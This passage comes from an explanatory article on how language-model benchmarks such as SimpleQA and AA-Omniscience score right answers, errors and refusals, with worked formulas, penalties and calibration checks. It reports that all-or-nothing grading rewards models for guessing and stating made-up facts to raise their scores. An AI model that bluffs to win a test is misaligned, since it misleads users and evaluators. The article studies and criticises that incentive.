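| Varied prompts with logistic regression | 1,000 | About 25 | Yes, for ranking only |
| APRICOT | 12,000 | 1 | No |
| Calib-n | About 1,000 to 2,000 per question set | 1 from each of five or seven models | No |
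| Generalized Correctness Model | About 10,000 for each of eight models | 1 | Yes, on Phi-3-mini |
| Asking a second model | None | 1 from each model | No training needed |

Someone has to write or buy the graded questions. Each additional commercial model adds a fee for every question and needs its own settings to produce a bare answer.

Asking a second model looks like the least expensive option, but the tester needs graded questions to tell whether the two models' errors are independent or mostly shared. A few hundred would be enough. If the models agreed on 300 graded questions and were right on 84% of them, the margin of error would be about four percentage points, which would rule out the 98% expected from independent errors. The service could then show 84% as its estimate whenever the two models agree.

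## How are correct answers, errors and refusals combined into one score?

When models are allowed to reply "I don't know," each may answer a different set of questions. Published test scores usually combine answers and refusals, so how a score treats refusals can determine which of two models looks more reliable.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right. A refusal counts the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise the score but can't lower it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model asked for a birthday it doesn't know. Naming a random date has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, and refusing has none.

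In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the way tests are scored is one reason models keep making things up. Developers want their models to do well on popular tests, and nine of the ten they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could still rate a refusal below a fair reply containing an invented fact. As an example of a model making things up, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply with only the day and month, if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

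OpenAI compares two of its small reasoning models on SimpleQA. The last two rows are calculated from its figures.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Refused | 1% | 52% |
| Share of attempts that were right | 24% | 46% |
| Right minus wrong, in points | −51 | −4 |

The older o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. If both models were equally accurate on the questions they both answered, only about 4% of o4-mini's 51 extra answers per 100 questions would have been right.

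The argument is that all-or-nothing grading gives a test-taker no incentive to refuse. It doesn't measure how much of the guessing comes from test scores rather than from other parts of training.

### Where the guesses come from

Kalai and colleagues also explain where a model's false answers come from. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text, and they prove that this would produce errors even if every sentence in the text were true.

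The proof uses the model as a classifier. Take an even mix of true statements and random false ones, and call a statement true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Then:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's own statements that are false, and err<sub>class</sub> is the share of the mix that it classifies wrongly. |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of plausible true statements divided by the number of plausible false ones, and *δ* measures miscalibration, which is usually small after pretraining. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio is only 1/364. If a birthday never appears in the training text, the model can't tell the right date from the others, and it will often state a wrong one.

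For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a base model's error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach it to refuse instead.

### What an error should cost

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a refusal earns nothing and a wrong answer costs *p* points. If the model's chance of being right is *q*, the expected score from answering is *q* − (1 − *q*)*p*. This is above zero only when:

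$$q > \frac{p}{1+p}$$

A tester who wants answers only above a confidence threshold *t* can deduct *p* = *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error.

| Cost of an error | Answering pays above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

(Kalai and colleagues list a cost of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their own formula gives 3.)

Poor calibration leads to bad decisions under this rule. In the Rosenblatt example, the model named Michio Sugeno in 70% of its attempts, but answers with that frequency were right only 55% of the time. If an error loses two points, answering raises the expected score only when the probability of being right is above 67%. A model that used 70% as that probability would answer, for an expected gain of 0.1 points. With the actual 55%, answering loses 0.35 points on average.

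Several exams have penalized wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want language-model tests to do the same and to state the confidence threshold and the penalty in each question's instructions. If the threshold isn't stated, a model that answers readily does best under a low penalty and one that often declines does best under a high penalty, and no model can be best under both unless it is always right. Kalai and colleagues also want to change the main tests that developers already compete on, because a few separate hallucination tests would have little influence by comparison.

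### The weakness of SimpleQA's F-score

SimpleQA reports an F-score, which is the harmonic mean of two figures: the share of all questions that the model gets right, and the share of its attempts that are right. With *c* right answers, *a* attempts and *N* questions, it simplifies to:

$$F = \frac{2c}{N + a}$$

One more guess adds 1 to *a*, and adds *q* to *c* on average. The guess raises the expected score if:

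$$\frac{2(c+q)}{N+a+1} > \frac{2c}{N+a} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > \frac{c}{N+a} = \frac{F}{2}$$

A guess therefore raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. This threshold is never above 50%, and it is lowest for the models with the lowest scores.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% of SimpleQA right and declined 35.0%, for an F-score of 35.0. Guessing on the questions it declined would raise its F-score if more than 17.5% of the guesses were right. If it had guessed on all of them and got 20% right, its F-score would have risen to 35.9, while its wrong answers would have gone from 36% of all questions to 64%. If the score were instead the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the same guesses would have lowered it from −7 to −28.

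The F-score is still better than accuracy at spotting reckless guessing. It puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead of o4-mini, by 30 to 24.

### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, penalizes errors. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics.

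An agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or dropped the ones that were ambiguous or depended on a particular document. One draft question was which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases have, so the agent specified the Privy Council case decided in 2020. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that questions written by GPT-5 might favor GPT models.

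The tested model has no search or other tools. It is told the topic and asked for "JUST the answer (no explanation)". It is also told that if it doesn't know, admitting it is better than giving a wrong answer. The prompt therefore permits refusals, but it doesn't give a confidence threshold for answering or mention the penalty for wrong answers. It also doesn't rule out hidden reasoning, and many of the published results come from models at high reasoning settings.

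A second model then grades each reply. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with human graders more closely than the three alternatives they tried. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the answer is 24.8. The grader should mark "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a reply saying the model isn't certain of the value as not attempted. The grading instructions also treat a reply as not attempted if it says the model doesn't know and then suggests two names, even when one of them is right, so a hedged guess of that kind neither adds to the score nor subtracts from it.

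Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *i* incorrect, *m* partially correct and *r* not attempted. The two main measures are:

$$\text{Index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + i + m + r} \qquad\qquad \text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{i + m + r}$$

The index runs from −100 to 100. An error subtracts one point, as Wei and colleagues suggested, so answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 50%. The hallucination rate is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, out of all those it failed to get right.

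At launch, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a program that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus led with an index of 4.8 and an accuracy of 36%. GPT-5 at high effort was more accurate, at 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, which works out to an index of about −10. The small Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% of the questions right, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so its index was higher than GPT-5's, at about −6.

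The leading model also varied by subject, which the overall index does not show. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Among open-weight models, accuracy rose with size, but larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. OpenAI offers a reason a small model can be good at refusing. A model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with a little ability has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

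### Results in late 2026

Artificial Analysis released a revised test in October 2026. According to the company, it has 3,000 questions and a new grader, GPT-5.6 Luna. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, and added new ones. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

These models led the revised test in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* before Gemini 4 Neon's release. The index is now called the net score.

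| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort, 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 at the next level down, 67% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% |
| Lowest hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

No GPT model ranks in the top three on any measure. In earlier results on the original questions, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first on accuracy, at 57%.

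Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate in the table, at 4%, but it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly. If it had, its net score would have been among the top three.

Whether Gemini 4 Carbon or Claude Fable 5.1 ranks higher depends on the measure. The other figures can be calculated from the published ones. For example, Carbon's accuracy *x* must satisfy *x* − 0.11(100 − *x*) = 54, so *x* is about 59%. The F-scores don't count partially correct answers as attempts.

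| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | About 59% | 68% | Fable |
| Wrong | About 5% | About 22% | Carbon |
| Refused or partially correct | About 37% | About 10% | |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | About 69% | Carbon |
| F-score | About 72 | About 72 | Level |
| Score if an error costs 0.5 | About 56 | About 57 | Too close to call |
| Net score (an error costs 1) | 54 | 46 | Carbon |
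| Score if an error costs 9 | About 18 | About −130 | Carbon |

Choosing the penalty means judging how much harm a wrong answer does. Jackson and colleagues have suggested that a later version could lower the penalty to half a point, which would remove Carbon's lead. Someone who checks every answer might prefer Fable, which gives about nine more correct answers per 100 questions than Carbon. Fable's 22 wrong answers, compared with Carbon's five, probably matter more for a service that shows answers unchecked.

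Small gaps in the ranking could easily come from the choice of questions. For example, Fable's net score is two points below Claude Opus 5.5's, but with 3,000 questions it has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

Some of the answers credited to Fable may also come from other models. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5.1 in September, it kept Anthropic's fallback enabled. The fallback sends requests flagged by a safety filter to Claude Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, which produced about 4% of the output across Artificial Analysis's main set of tests. The October results for the Claude models have the same fallback label.

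### A problem with the hallucination rate

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the combined number of wrong answers and refusals. This differs from the share of all answers that are wrong, so a model can have a higher hallucination rate than another while giving fewer wrong answers. A model that gets 95 of 100 questions right and the other five wrong has a rate of 100%. One that gets 20 right, gets 40 wrong and refuses 40 has a rate of 50%, although it gives eight times as many wrong answers.

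The rate can also rise when a model improves. If a model learns the answer to a question it used to refuse, it makes the same number of errors but one fewer refusal, so errors become a larger share of the questions it didn't get right.

As a result, a model can score slightly lower on Artificial Analysis' general ranking, the Intelligence Index, by answering more questions correctly. AA-Omniscience accounts for up to 15 of the index's 100 points, with ten for accuracy and five for a low hallucination rate. By the rounded figures above, Fable 5.1 earns 6.80 + 1.56 = 8.36 points. If it correctly answered some of the questions it now refuses, amounting to 1% of all questions, it would earn 6.90 + 1.45 = 8.35. A program that refused everything would earn five points.

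A model can therefore improve on the index even if its hallucination rate rises. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored seven points higher on the index than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but that its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50%.

### Do refusals reflect confidence?

A refusal is useful evidence only if the model tends to refuse the questions it would get wrong. Its refusals could instead depend on the topic, the wording of the prompt, or a general habit of caution.

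Two versions of Claude Fable show that a model can answer more questions without improving its score on the index. On the original AA-Omniscience questions, Artificial Analysis reports an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6% for Fable 5, compared with 67.2% and 72.6% for Fable 5.1. Per 100 questions, the newer model gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, so the index stayed level. If each error had subtracted nine points, Fable 5.1 would have scored about 14 points lower than Fable 5.

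A tester with black-box access can check a model's refusals in two rounds. In the first, the prompt requires an answer, and the tester asks each question 20 times to measure how often each answer appears. In the second, the prompt allows "I don't know". If refusals reflect confidence, the model should refuse most often on the questions where its forced answers varied. The tester can also grade the forced answers to the questions that the model later refused. If half of them are right, the refusals are losing a lot of useful answers.

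By this standard, DeepSeek-V3 did badly on the birthday question. It never refused, even though its answer changed on every attempt, which is a clear sign that it had not learned the date.

Even a strong correlation between answer frequency and refusals would not show what causes the refusals, because hard questions could produce both varied answers and refusals. To show that confidence determines whether the model refuses, an experimenter would have to change the model's confidence while keeping the question the same. That is difficult without access to the model's internal state.

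### Does a model follow a stated threshold?

Telling a model to answer only if it is at least 75% sure helps only if the model can act on that number. Kalai and colleagues use the term behavioural calibration for a model's ability to answer when its chance of being right is above the stated threshold and refuse otherwise. The model doesn't have to write a probability. They propose checking this ability by comparing right and wrong answers across several thresholds, and leave open whether existing models would pass.

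The table illustrates such a check with invented results for two models on 100 questions. Each cell gives the numbers of correct answers, errors and refusals, then the score.

| Stated threshold | Cost of an error | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 63 / 12 / 25, score 51 | 63 / 12 / 25, score 51 |
| 75% | 3 | 54 / 6 / 40, score 36 | 63 / 12 / 25, score 27 |
| 90% | 9 | 38 / 2 / 60, score 20 | 63 / 12 / 25, score −45 |

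Model D ignores the threshold, but a test at the 50% threshold alone could not distinguish it from Model C. Checking whether the share of correct attempts meets the threshold would not reveal the problem either. At the 75% threshold, 84% of Model D's attempts are right, because its many easy answers make up for the doubtful ones.

The answers that a model drops as the threshold rises are more informative. When the threshold rises from 50% to 75%, Model C drops 15 answers, of which nine (60%) were right. When it rises from 75% to 90%, the model drops 20, of which 16 (80%) were right. Both percentages are within the confidence range of the dropped answers, as they should be.

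Developers could train a model to pass this check by stating a different threshold with each practice question and scoring the reply with the matching penalty. Always guessing would then lose the model many points when the threshold is high, while always refusing would earn it nothing when the threshold is low.

A service can also apply the threshold itself. It can require the model to answer every time, convert the answer frequency into a chance of being right, and hide answers whose chance is below the threshold. For the Rosenblatt question, the converted chance is 55%, so the service would show "Michio Sugeno" at a threshold of 50% but not at 75%. The service can change the threshold later without querying the model again.

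### How these scores differ from calibration

A penalised score mixes what a model knows with how willing it is to answer. If *A* is the share of questions that the model attempts and *s* is the share of those attempts that are right, then, ignoring partially correct answers:

$$\text{Index} = 100 \cdot A\,(2s - 1)$$

A model that attempts every question and gets 60% right scores 20 on the index, with 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones per 100 questions. A model that attempts 40% of the questions and gets 75% of those right also scores 20, with 30 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 60 refusals. Because the scores are the same, readers need the counts of right, wrong and refused answers to tell the two models apart.

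The model's confidence also affects the score only by putting each answer above or below the threshold. With a penalty of one point per error, an answer gets the same score whether the model is 51% or 99% sure of it. The Brier score and ECE do depend on that difference.

The two estimators from the earlier ten-question example show how much can depend on the threshold. Estimator A gave all ten answers a confidence of 0.6, while B gave 0.9 to the six right ones and 0.8 to the four wrong ones. Suppose a service shows only answers with a confidence above the threshold:

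| Threshold | Cost of an error | Score with A | Score with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 3 | 0 | −6 |
| 85% | 5.67 | 0 | 6 |

At a threshold of 50%, both estimators accept all ten answers. At 75%, A rejects all ten, while B still accepts four errors. At 85%, B accepts all the correct answers and no errors.

Averaging over every threshold leads back to the Brier score. To give each threshold a comparable weight, multiply its points by 1 − *t*, so that a right answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one costs *t*. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, an answer with confidence *k* has an average score of:

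$$\int_0^k (y - t)\,dt = yk - \frac{k^2}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\,y - (k - y)^2\right]$$

The last term in the brackets is the squared error that the Brier score averages. Over a whole test, the result is accuracy minus the Brier score, divided by two, which is 0.18 for Estimator A and 0.169 for B. The expression in the brackets is also the reward that RLCR uses to train models to state their confidence. Training with that reward is therefore equivalent to scoring a model's decisions at all thresholds, whereas the AA-Omniscience index scores them only at 50%.
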